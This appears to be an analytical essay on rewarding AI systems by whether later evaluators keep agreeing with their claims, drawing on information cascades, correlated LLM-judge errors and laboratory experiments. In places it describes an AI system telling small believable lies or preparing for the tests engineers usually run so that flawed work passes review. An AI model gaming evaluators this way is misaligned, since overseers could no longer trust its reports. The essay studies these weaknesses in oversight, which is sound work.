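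Even when the distortion is small, a small lie might earn a slightly higher reward than honesty. Theorem 2 shows that enough later signals remove this advantage. A forecaster can choose only among reports that some possible piece of evidence would justify, so there is a smallest possible lie, and with enough signals even that lie earns less on average than honesty. For tests that are right 70% of the time and a starting probability of 0.5, fourteen signals are enough to guarantee this. If forecasters can have more finely graded evidence, smaller lies become believable, and each halving of the smallest gap between reports adds about sixteen signals to the number required for the guarantee, other things being equal. An AI system can pitch a written argument at almost any strength, so its smallest believable lie may be very small.

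Srinivasan and colleagues prove a similar result for payment by improvement, and conclude that honest reporting is an equilibrium of the market. If everyone else is honest and believes the reports they see, nobody can expect to gain by lying. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone repeats 0.8 because they expect everyone else to. Payment by improvement makes this unattractive, because everyone after the first forecaster gets zero. A reward based on the share of later evaluators who agree would give the maximum for the same behaviour.

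The theory also lacks a practical test, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for one. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* classes their scheme as sequential peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports with those of others. The review is sceptical of ordinary betting markets that settle at their own closing price, since nothing outside the market anchors that price. One such market, on whether scientific findings would replicate, predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. Its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected the replications to determine their payments, so their success is weak evidence of how people trade when only the closing price counts.

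### Whether AI oversight meets the assumptions

The assumption of a common prior is already doubtful when one party is an AI system. In the model, a forecaster who sees a report of 0.95 can work out the evidence behind it, but an engineer who reads that number from an AI system cannot tell whether the system ran a hundred tests or just tends to sound confident. If the engineer wrongly takes the number for strong evidence, the later verdict will rest on that mistake even if the rest of the reasoning is correct. A long record of how often the system's claims at 0.95 turned out to be true would help, but someone would have to check those claims independently.

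#### Independent evidence

Conditional independence is the assumption with the most direct evidence against it, at least when AI models are the evaluators. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

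The models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine models, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Unfindable flaws set a similar limit, because more evaluators cannot compensate for a weakness they share.

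All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, or 14% with a finer measure. The panel also had only 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes on three other sets of questions, including one about which of two AI responses was better.

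More capable models do not seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three judges' votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Using different companies' models made little difference, since across the six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

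Approval from just one of these judges is still good evidence. At 92% accuracy, it has a likelihood ratio of 11.5, nearly as high as the ratio for approvals from three independent engineers who are each right 70% of the time. The second and third judges' opinions add little, since the majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, average accuracy fell to 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority did no better than a typical member.

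Hossain and colleagues made their panel more independent by adding weaker models. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges alone. Effective votes measure how far errors average out, so they correspond only loosely to the k signals in Theorem 1. Still, a panel limited to three or four effective votes falls far short of the 26 signals the theorem requires at 70% accuracy.

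The theorem also requires that the first party cannot see the later signals. A model that has learned which two or three tests engineers usually run can prepare for them, and passing those tests is then weak evidence that the code is sound. People who all read the AI system's argument have another source of shared error, because one misleading paragraph can affect every verdict.

#### Rational and honest evaluators

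In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models revise their beliefs rationally. A separate model estimated the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning. The researchers then checked whether the starting belief predicted the direction of the change. A score of zero means it did not. A score of 0.1 means a model starting at 0.9 moves up by 0.08 more, on average, than one starting at 0.1.

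For models reasoning alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on a Reddit forum's contested opinions, which have no correct answers. On the forecasting questions, combinations with larger scores tended to give less accurate predictions. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old, and the results may not hold for newer ones. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

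A positive score is a problem for a durability reward. If a later evaluator leans towards yes and becomes more confident just by thinking longer, the later evaluation will seem to confirm the first without adding evidence.

People can also revise their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin found that the beliefs of more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Evaluators like these would sometimes drop a sound claim because of weak evidence and then return to it. Beliefs don't always move in a distorted way, since prices on a large sports betting market came close to the rational pattern once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

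The final evaluator must also be honest. The flat fee removes any financial reason to lie, but it gives the last few evaluators no reason to work hard. Srinivasan and colleagues note that if gathering evidence takes effort, conditional independence may fail, because what people see then depends on how hard they look. They also suggest placing k trusted forecasters at the end. An AI developer would then have to find perhaps dozens of trustworthy evaluators with separate evidence about each claim, and a developer who had them could ask them to judge the work directly. A durability reward would save effort mainly if the developer used these evaluators only on a random sample of claims.

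### The end of inquiry and a fixed date

Charles Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which one person might measure from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and a third with laboratory equipment. Their results differ at first but converge as each method improves. This agreement is impressive because the methods have different sources of error, which is close to what conditional independence requires.

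Peirce did not think actual agreement was enough to make a belief true. He conceded that human perversity might cause everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. The proposition would still not be true, because investigation carried far enough would overturn it, even if a later species had to do the investigating. A reward that depends on what evaluators believe after six months, or even a thousand years, therefore measures something different from truth as Peirce defined it.

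Peirce also considered facts whose evidence seems lost, such as forgotten details of history, and replied that nobody can say what a billion years of science would not discover. Catherine Legg, who defends his account, discusses the objection that such faith in convergence is too optimistic. A developer faces a more immediate version of the problem if someone has deleted the server's logs, because later engineers may be unable to establish whether an attacker got in last March.

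Crispin Wright (1998), in *Truth*, describes a related idea called superassertibility. A proposition is superassertible if someone investigating it in the actual world could become justified in accepting it, and that justification would last however much more relevant information they gathered. Superassertibility resembles a durability reward with no deadline, but it is stricter. It requires people to be justified in accepting the claim, while a reward can depend only on whether they do accept it. It also covers all the relevant information that anyone could gather, whereas the later engineers may not have looked for any.

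Wright argues that superassertibility can serve as truth in some subjects, but not where a claim can be true even though no evidence for it is available. Whether a summary is fair may depend only on whether careful readers would keep finding it fair as they learned more, so later agreement could come close to truth there, given enough scrutiny. It could still miss the truth about whether an attacker has copied a password file, because that is a fact about the past and evidence of it may not exist.

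Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that Wright's definition doesn't allow for tests that are not "sure fire" even under the best conditions, as many are not. With enough fallible checks, even sound code will probably fail one by chance, which was the problem with the survival formula. For claims tested this way, it makes more sense to ask where the balance of evidence settles than whether every check was favourable.

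#### True claims that fail for a while

Accurate but incomplete evidence can lead people away from the truth. Philosophers call something that undermines a justified belief a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives a well-known example of a misleading one. You see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother then testifies that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. Anyone who hears this has good reason to doubt that you saw Tom. But the mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Once people learn this, the belief that Tom stole the book is justified again.

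If the reward date falls between the mother's testimony and the discovery that she lied, a true claim goes unrewarded, even though every evaluator behaved reasonably. The same could happen to the password change if a security scanner reports a flaw in month five and the engineers learn in month seven that the scanner was faulty. Waiting longer would help here, but another misleading report might arrive just before the new date.

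False evidence can also reach more people than the correction does. In an example by Gilbert Harman, a newspaper accurately reports that a political leader has been assassinated, but loyalists announce on television that the bullet killed someone else, and most of the country hears this denial. A survey that evening would find widespread doubt about the true report, and asking more people would not help, because most of them would have heard the same denial.

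When misleading evidence temporarily defeats true claims, it harms those claims more than it reduces confidence in the claims that survive. In the earlier example, where a fifth of flaws were unfindable, a change that passed three checks had a 73% probability of being sound. If misleading evidence also defeats one sound change in ten before the deadline, that probability falls only to 71%. The greater harm is that the developer withholds reward from a tenth of the sound work, and training then makes that work less likely.

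## How a chain of evaluators can settle on a false claim

Evaluators who have good evidence and reason perfectly can still agree on a false claim if they judge one after another and see the earlier verdicts. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, independently explained how. In both models, repeating the earlier verdicts can become each evaluator's best choice, which starts an information cascade.

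Banerjee describes people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. At first, everyone thinks A is more likely to be the better one. Each person also has a private signal, meaning evidence that nobody else has seen, and all the signals are equally reliable. The first person's signal favours A, so they go to A. The second person's signal favours B. The two signals cancel out, so the second person follows the initial opinion and also goes to A. Since the second person would have gone to A with either signal, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision as the second. Everyone ends up at A, even if nearly all of their signals favoured B.

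### The basic model, one engineer at a time

Suppose again that the password change is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that each engineer's own examination is right 70% of the time. This time the engineers judge in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Each gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right, or follows their own examination if the evidence is evenly balanced.

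1. Ann has only her own examination to go on, so her verdict reveals what she found. Say she approves the change. The probability that it is sound is now 70%.
2. Ben can infer that Ann's examination was favourable. If his is too, he approves. If he finds a problem, the two results cancel out and he goes with his own, so he rejects. Either way, his verdict also reveals what he found.
3. Say Ben approves. Two favourable examinations put the odds at (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. If Carol finds a problem, the odds fall to 2.3 to 1, or 70%. She approves anyway.
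4. Dan knows that Carol would have approved whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same decision as she did and also approves, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Ben disagree, their results cancel out and Carol is in the position Ann was in at the start.

Now suppose the change is flawed. Ann and Ben both wrongly approve it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, both reject it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and disagree with probability 0.42. A disagreement only restarts the process, so the chance that the chain eventually settles on approval is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. After ten verdicts, only about 1% of chains are still unsettled.

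The error rate depends on how engineers break ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, gives a formula for the case where engineers toss a coin instead. The chain is then wrong 24.7% of the time, because Carol cannot tell whether Ben's approval came from his examination or from the coin.

The order of the engineers matters too. If the first two examinations are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone approves the change, but if the same four results come in the opposite order, everyone rejects it.

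### What the hundredth agreement adds

The probability that the change is sound is 84.5% after two approvals and still 84.5% after a hundred, because the last 98 engineers would have approved the change whatever they found. A developer who treated ten of these approvals as independent judgements would calculate the earlier figure of 99.98%.

The durability reward has the same flaw. Suppose Ann is the first evaluator and the others are the later ones. If Ann accepts a flawed change, Ben also accepts it 30% of the time, and then everyone after him does too. The survival formula therefore gives the full reward to 30% of the flawed changes that Ann accepts, whether the developer waits for two later verdicts or a hundred. If the later engineers judged independently, only 2.7% of those changes would survive three later verdicts, and 0.0006% would survive ten. Sound changes that Ann accepts survive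 70% of the time, so surviving a hundred later verdicts is no better evidence that a change is sound than passing one independent check.

The share formula is more lenient because evaluators later in the chain can return to approving a change after an early objection. As the number of verdicts grows, the reward approaches its maximum for 41% of the flawed changes that Ann accepts.

A cascade can also start before Ben's verdict. If Ann is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Ben's best choice is to copy her even when he finds a problem. The same is true for everyone else, so the final verdict is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that evidence everyone sees at the start has the same effect if it is slightly more reliable than any one person's private signal.

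An AI system's own argument could be public evidence of this kind. Suppose the engineers all believe that such arguments are right 75% of the time. After reading one, they put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the change, and finding a problem lowers them only to 1.3 to 1. Ann would approve the change whatever she found, and so would everyone after her. Even the first verdict would then add no evidence about the code beyond the argument itself.

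### When learning continues

The cascade depends on the engineers answering only yes or no. If Carol stated a probability, she would say 93% after a favourable examination and 70% after an unfavourable one, so Dan could work out what she had found. The shared estimate would get closer to the truth with each engineer. Self-resolving prediction markets avoid cascades because their forecasters report probabilities.

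Adding an "unsure" option is not enough and can make things worse. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "unsure" as 0.5, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. For an evaluator who is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.3 for a definite answer and 0.25 for "unsure". The first evaluator therefore says "unsure" whatever they found, and so does everyone else. With two more options, at 0.25 and 0.75, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if the evaluators are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

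A chain's ability to correct itself also depends on how strong each evaluator's evidence can be. In the example, no examination can change the odds by a factor of more than 2.3, so no single evaluator can overturn odds of 5.4 to 1. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that a chain of yes-or-no verdicts is certain to settle on the truth in the long run only if there is no limit to how strong one evaluator's evidence can be. An engineer who logs in with an empty password has nearly conclusive evidence and would reject the change despite a hundred approvals. A durability reward should therefore work better for claims that a single demonstration can refute than for claims such as "this summary is fair", about which each reader can form only an impression. Even if decisive evidence exists, the chain may take a very long time to correct itself, and in practice nobody can tell whether such evidence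 is extremely rare or doesn't exist.

Finally, the engineers have to see the earlier verdicts. If they saw none, each would report their own finding, so a hundred verdicts would contain a hundred pieces of evidence. Hiding only part of the history may not help. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version in which each evaluator sees just one earlier verdict, chosen at random. Learning still stops, because once a randomly chosen verdict is more reliable than an evaluator's own examination, everyone copies the verdict they see.

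Showing evaluators only the approvals can be worse than showing them everything. In another model, evaluators see how many people have approved but not how many have rejected, and they don't know how many people came before them. A large group then always ends up approving, whether or not the claim is true. A code-review page could create these conditions if it counted approvals but did not list the engineers who looked at the change and declined to approve it.

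### Why cascades break easily

The best defense of the durability reward is that cascades are fragile. A hundred approvals may depend on only two examinations, so a little new evidence can restart the evaluation.

New evidence is much more likely to overturn a false claim than a true one. Suppose a hundred engineers have approved the flawed change, and someone then publishes the result of a new test that is also right 70% of the time. The result shows a problem, which lowers the odds that the change is sound from 5.4:1 to 2.3:1. If the next engineer also finds a problem, the evidence is evenly balanced, and they reject the change. Once the test result is published, there is a 59% chance that the engineers eventually settle on rejection. If the change were sound and the test result misleading, that chance would be less than 5%, because the later examinations would mostly be favourable.

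Although the test may also miss the flaw, publishing the result of one such test still reduces the share of flawed changes that end up approved from 15.5% to about 10%, and further tests would reduce it more. A six-month wait could therefore help if it brings incident reports, new attack tools or results from other companies. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the mere possibility of a change in the facts can be enough to break a cascade. An update to the encryption library might do this if engineers think it could have made the old approvals obsolete.

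This reply assumes that the engineers know most of the approvals are copies. If they count ten approvals as ten separate examinations, they need ten contrary tests to return to even odds, instead of the two they would need if they understood that only the first two approvals contained evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In models that include it, longer runs of agreement are harder to break, and a group can become almost certain of something false.

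### The cost of checking

So far the engineers have examined the code for free. If an examination takes any effort, the chain can contain even less evidence.

After Ann approves the change, Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that it is sound. If he examined it and the result was favourable, he would approve it. If the result was unfavourable, the odds would be even, and approving would be as good as rejecting. Examining the change cannot make him more likely to be right, so he skips it and copies Ann. Carol realises that Ben has copied Ann, and does the same. Every flawed change that Ann accepts then gets the full durability reward, compared with 30% of them when checking is free.

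A more accurate check may still be worth the effort, but less so with each approval. An auditor who is right 90% of the time gains 20 percentage points of accuracy by checking the code after one approval. If two engineers have each examined the code and approved it, the gain falls to 5.5 points. If three have, the auditor gains nothing, because their agreement is 93% reliable and the auditor's own check is only 90% reliable. An auditor who mistakes copied approvals for genuine ones will therefore stop checking too early.

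Evaluators may also fail to find decisive evidence because looking for it takes effort. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in several different models, even when very strong evidence is available, learning eventually stops unless some evaluators can check with almost no effort. It also stops if evaluators can ask the previous one for their reasons but asking takes a little effort. The empty-password flaw might take only ten minutes to find, but someone has to spend those ten minutes checking code that everyone already believes is safe.

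### Objections that go unrecorded

Even if every engineer checks honestly and independently, the record can mislead later readers. An engineer who finds nothing wrong can approve the change with one click, but one with a vague worry may not have time to write it up. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same problem in science, where journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

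In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each publication, without knowing that some results are missing. The testing continues until readers are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it as false.

In the model, an engineer who examines flawed code records an approval with probability 0.3 and an objection with probability 0.7 × r, where r is the fraction of their objections that engineers record. The two probabilities are equal when r is 3/7, or about 43%, and more checking helps only if r is higher than that. If r is lower, approvals of flawed code will outnumber objections on average, and each new entry tends to make readers more confident that the code is safe.

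Suppose the developer keeps collecting verdicts until either approvals or objections are ahead by a fixed number. These are the shares of flawed changes that end up accepted:

| Lead required | All objections recorded | 60% recorded | 20% recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 34% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 16% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3% | 99.95% |

Requiring a larger lead protects the developer when engineers record most of their objections. When they record only a fifth, a larger lead makes the result worse, because a lucky run of objections is less likely to stop a longer process. Nissen and colleagues found the same pattern. With a false-positive rate of 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results published, stricter standards of evidence led readers to accept more false claims. Waiting for more later verdicts is also a stricter standard, so a longer durability test is not always safer.

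Reporting can be this selective in practice. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but of the 24 negative studies, they published only 3 as negative and another 5 as positive. Drug trials often have a lot of money at stake, and engineers may well report problems more often than drug researchers do.

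A developer who knew the reporting rate could correct for the missing objections. If engineers record 20% of their objections, approvals make up 68% of the recorded verdicts on flawed code and 92% of those on sound code. With enough verdicts, flawed and sound code are easy to tell apart, but only for a developer who knows to expect these percentages.

Selective reporting may also weaken as a claim becomes established, because refuting something that everyone believes is more surprising. Nissen and colleagues point to a hypothesis in evolutionary ecology that linked bodily symmetry to attractiveness. The first papers all reported strong effects, but later ones increasingly found none. When their model made negative results easier to publish as belief in a claim rose, readers accepted far fewer false claims in many scenarios. Widely used security code may benefit in this way, because finding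 a hole in it can make an engineer's reputation, an incentive that obscure internal tools lack.

### Early agreement in well-connected groups

In the models above, people keep giving verdicts after learning has stopped. A group can also stop producing the evidence that would correct it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) examines how this depends on who talks to whom.

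*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they think is better, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If an unlucky batch of results convinces all the doctors that the new drug is worse, they stop prescribing it, so they get no more evidence about it and never discover their mistake.

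When every doctor talks to every other, one unlucky batch of results can persuade the whole group that the new drug is worse. If the doctors form a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, some are likely to keep prescribing the new drug long enough to collect better evidence. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Densely connected groups were more prone to agree before they had gathered or shared the available evidence. A durability reward could then go to an AI system for saying that the new drug is worse, because nobody is still collecting the data that would refute it.

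Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse groups was often small or absent. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It was larger when each doctor treated fewer patients, because small batches are more often misleading. In large groups, sparse connections improved accuracy only slightly and made learning much slower. A hundred fully connected doctors chose the better drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while a ring of a hundred doctors always chose it but took 1,977 rounds.

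Dense connections can even be an advantage, as in related models where people regularly tried the option they thought was worse, and in others where biased participants were trying to sway the group. Zollman (2025) agrees in the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the value of keeping a variety of opinions depends critically on how difficult the problem is. A developer would most want later evaluators for difficult claims, so the effect could matter for a durability reward. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which settings of these simple models, if any, match a real research community.

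Some evidence from biomedicine suggests that agreement within closely connected groups is less reliable. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes research on claims about how drugs affect particular genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several papers supporting the same claim, they were more likely to rely on the same literature and methods and to agree with their own earlier work. Their claims were also much less likely to replicate. This fits the idea that people who use the same methods make the same mistakes, which is a simpler explanation than Zollman's model. The comparison is observational, so the closely connected groups may have differed from the others in other ways.

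### Evaluators who learn from the AI system

An evaluator can also mistake their own earlier opinion for someone else's. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy and Poor, 2013) calls this "data incest". In its example, a customer posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second customer reads the rating, visits the restaurant and, influenced by what they read, also posts a poor rating. The first customer takes this as confirmation and posts another poor rating.

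The same loop can form between an AI system and its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people estimating an unknown number. At each step, everyone gets a new, independent measurement. The AI system also learns from each person's current estimate, and each person learns from the AI system's. People treat the AI system's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates.

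Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how much the AI system and the people trust each other. Here trust is the weight that one party gives to another's confidence, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it in full. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI system. Let λ₁ be its trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in it. False beliefs become locked in when

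(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If the AI system becomes more confident by one unit, each of the N − 1 people adds λ₂ units to their own confidence, and the AI system then adds λ₁ times each person's increase to its own. The AI system therefore gains (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units in return. If this is more than one unit, the confidence produced by the feedback grows exponentially. Confidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate, so it can never outweigh the early errors. If the return is less than one unit, the new measurements eventually outweigh those errors and the estimates converge on the truth.

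With a hundred people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in. With three engineers, trust would have to be about 0.58. A durability reward would create this loop if the later engineers asked the AI system about its own code and the developer then trained the system on their verdicts.

These false beliefs are much harder to dislodge than those in a cascade. The participants share numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no verdicts and receive fresh evidence at every step, but still go wrong because they count the same evidence many times. However, the theorem shows only that the group misses the exact value, so the error could be small. It also assumes that nobody notices the loop. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust others less as a group grows, and that fact-checking can pull beliefs back towards the truth.

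They also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics tested, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies received no new evidence and the topics were largely matters of opinion, so the simulation shows how agreement can form but not whether it would last if the copies were shown contrary facts.

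Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the models were learning from users and reinforcing their beliefs, diversity should have fallen over time, and faster after each switch to a version trained on newer data.

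On these topics, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. But on the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and how they used the service. All six measures then pointed to a loss of diversity after version switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

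This is weak evidence for the feedback loop and no evidence that it preserves false beliefs. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer data, and people can ask about a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false. Qiu and colleagues call their findings preliminary and propose randomised experiments. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes the answers some people see.

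## Laboratory experiments on people who judge in sequence

People form cascades in experiments, but they break them far more often than the theory predicts. Most of the evidence comes from a guessing game that *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) used to test the cascade model.

### The urn game

Two-thirds of the balls in one urn are red, and two-thirds of the balls in another are blue. The experimenter picks one of the urns at random and keeps the choice secret. Six participants then take turns guessing which urn it is. Before guessing, each draws one ball that nobody else sees. They also know what everyone before them guessed. At the end, the experimenter reveals the urn and pays everyone who guessed correctly.

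Cascades can start here in the same way as among the engineers. Suppose the first two participants both draw red balls and guess red. If the third draws a blue ball, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of the red urn, so the best guess is red. A fifth of the cascades that start this way will settle on the wrong urn, because two misleading draws are a quarter as likely as two accurate ones.

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) compared their results with 45 of Anderson and Holt's sequences. In 64% of those sequences, a cascade formed and lasted until the sixth guess. In another 27%, a cascade formed and then broke, which should not happen if everyone is rational. Participants went against the cascade more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time even when their ball agreed with it.

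These departures from the theory make later agreement slightly informative. If the two rates are 25% and 5%, the next participant joins a correct cascade 88% of the time and a wrong one 82% of the time, so each new agreement multiplies the odds that the cascade is right by 1.08. The factor is 1 in the theory and 2 for an independent draw, so about nine of these agreements provide as much evidence as one independent draw. If a durability reward required ten later participants to agree, 29% of correct cascades and 13% of wrong ones would meet that requirement.

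### Paying to look

In the basic game, participants draw a ball for free. If each draw costs money, the theory predicts that only the first participant will buy one and everyone else will copy that participant. *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) tested this by charging a small fee for each draw. Participants bought too many draws, although they bought fewer as a cascade went on.

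Kübler and Weizsäcker explain this by how many steps of reasoning people take. Participants had to work out what a predecessor's guess revealed, then what that predecessor had inferred from earlier guesses, and their inferences became much less reliable with each step. Participants also seem to have overestimated how often their predecessors made mistakes, which gave them a reason to check for themselves.

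This helps a durability reward, because later engineers who distrust earlier approvals will keep examining the code. But the fee was small and drawing a ball took no work. Someone who would pay a few cents to see a ball might not spend two days auditing a password check that three colleagues have approved.

### Longer sequences

Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, because six guesses leave little time for a cascade to break and re-form. The participants, students at two Californian universities, earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. Each draw indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time in some sessions and only five-ninths of the time (56%) in others. The researchers counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two informative guesses.

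| Accuracy of a draw | People in sequence | Sequences | Sequences with one unbroken cascade | Cascades per sequence | Average followers per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

In theory, nearly every sequence should contain one cascade that never breaks, but only 25 of the 322 sequences did. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted it. If the next person's ball agreed with the broken cascade, they went back to it about 90% of the time.

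Wrong cascades were more fragile than correct ones. After a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time, while after a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time. The last cascade in a sequence was therefore more likely to be right than the first. Among people who drew misleading balls, those later in the sequence also guessed correctly more often.

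Even so, when a wrong cascade broke, it re-formed on the same wrong urn nearly four times in five. The figure was 89% in sequences of 40 people where each draw pointed to the right urn 56% of the time. In two of the 322 sequences, every participant guessed wrong. A reward given on a fixed date could easily come before later evaluators correct a mistake.

Better evidence made cascades last longer. In one extra session, where each draw was right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences settled into a cascade that lasted through all 20 guesses. At that accuracy, the theory predicts that only about 10% of cascades will be wrong, but people would rarely correct the wrong ones. Competent engineers may therefore be right more often than these students but worse at noticing when their predecessors were wrong.

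To explain the pattern, Goeree and colleagues used a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake costs little, and everyone allows for this. In this model, every guess is at least somewhat informative, and the shared belief converges on the truth in the long run. The model fitted much better when it allowed participants to overweight the balls they drew themselves. On average, people treated one draw of their own as if it were about two and a half draws.

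### Trusting one's own evidence too much

The same bias appears across many experiments. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 versions of the game. This gave enough guesses to estimate which choice paid best in each situation, based on how earlier participants actually behaved rather than how they would behave in theory.

When following others would have earned them more than trusting their own ball, participants in Weizsäcker's data made the wrong choice more often than not. They earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than they would have by guessing at random. A rational person would go against their own ball whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. The third participant in the example above, who sees two guesses for red and draws a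 blue ball, faces odds of exactly 2 to 1.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated how accurate the draws were instead of using the true figures, which the experimenters knew. Their comment on his paper used the true figures and found that participants still followed others too little, but that the bias was significantly smaller.

Some researchers have asked participants for finer answers than a choice between two urns. Angrisani and colleagues (2021) let participants respond on a continuous scale, which helps to separate explanations of why people overweight their own evidence. According to the literature review in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found that people overweight their own evidence only when it conflicts with what they have learned from others. If engineers behave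 the same way, one who finds a problem will object even after several approvals, while one who finds nothing wrong will not become overconfident. This would make objections more common without inflating agreement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People also make the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to a crowd whose members have copied one another. In *Are longer cascades more stable?*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005) compared cascade experiments from several laboratories. In all of them, participants were more willing to follow a bigger crowd, although in theory the extra members add no evidence.

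Some of this extra trust is reasonable. Real participants often break a cascade when their ball contradicts it, so a long cascade has passed some weak tests. But a factor of 1.08 for each agreement justifies only a slow increase in confidence.

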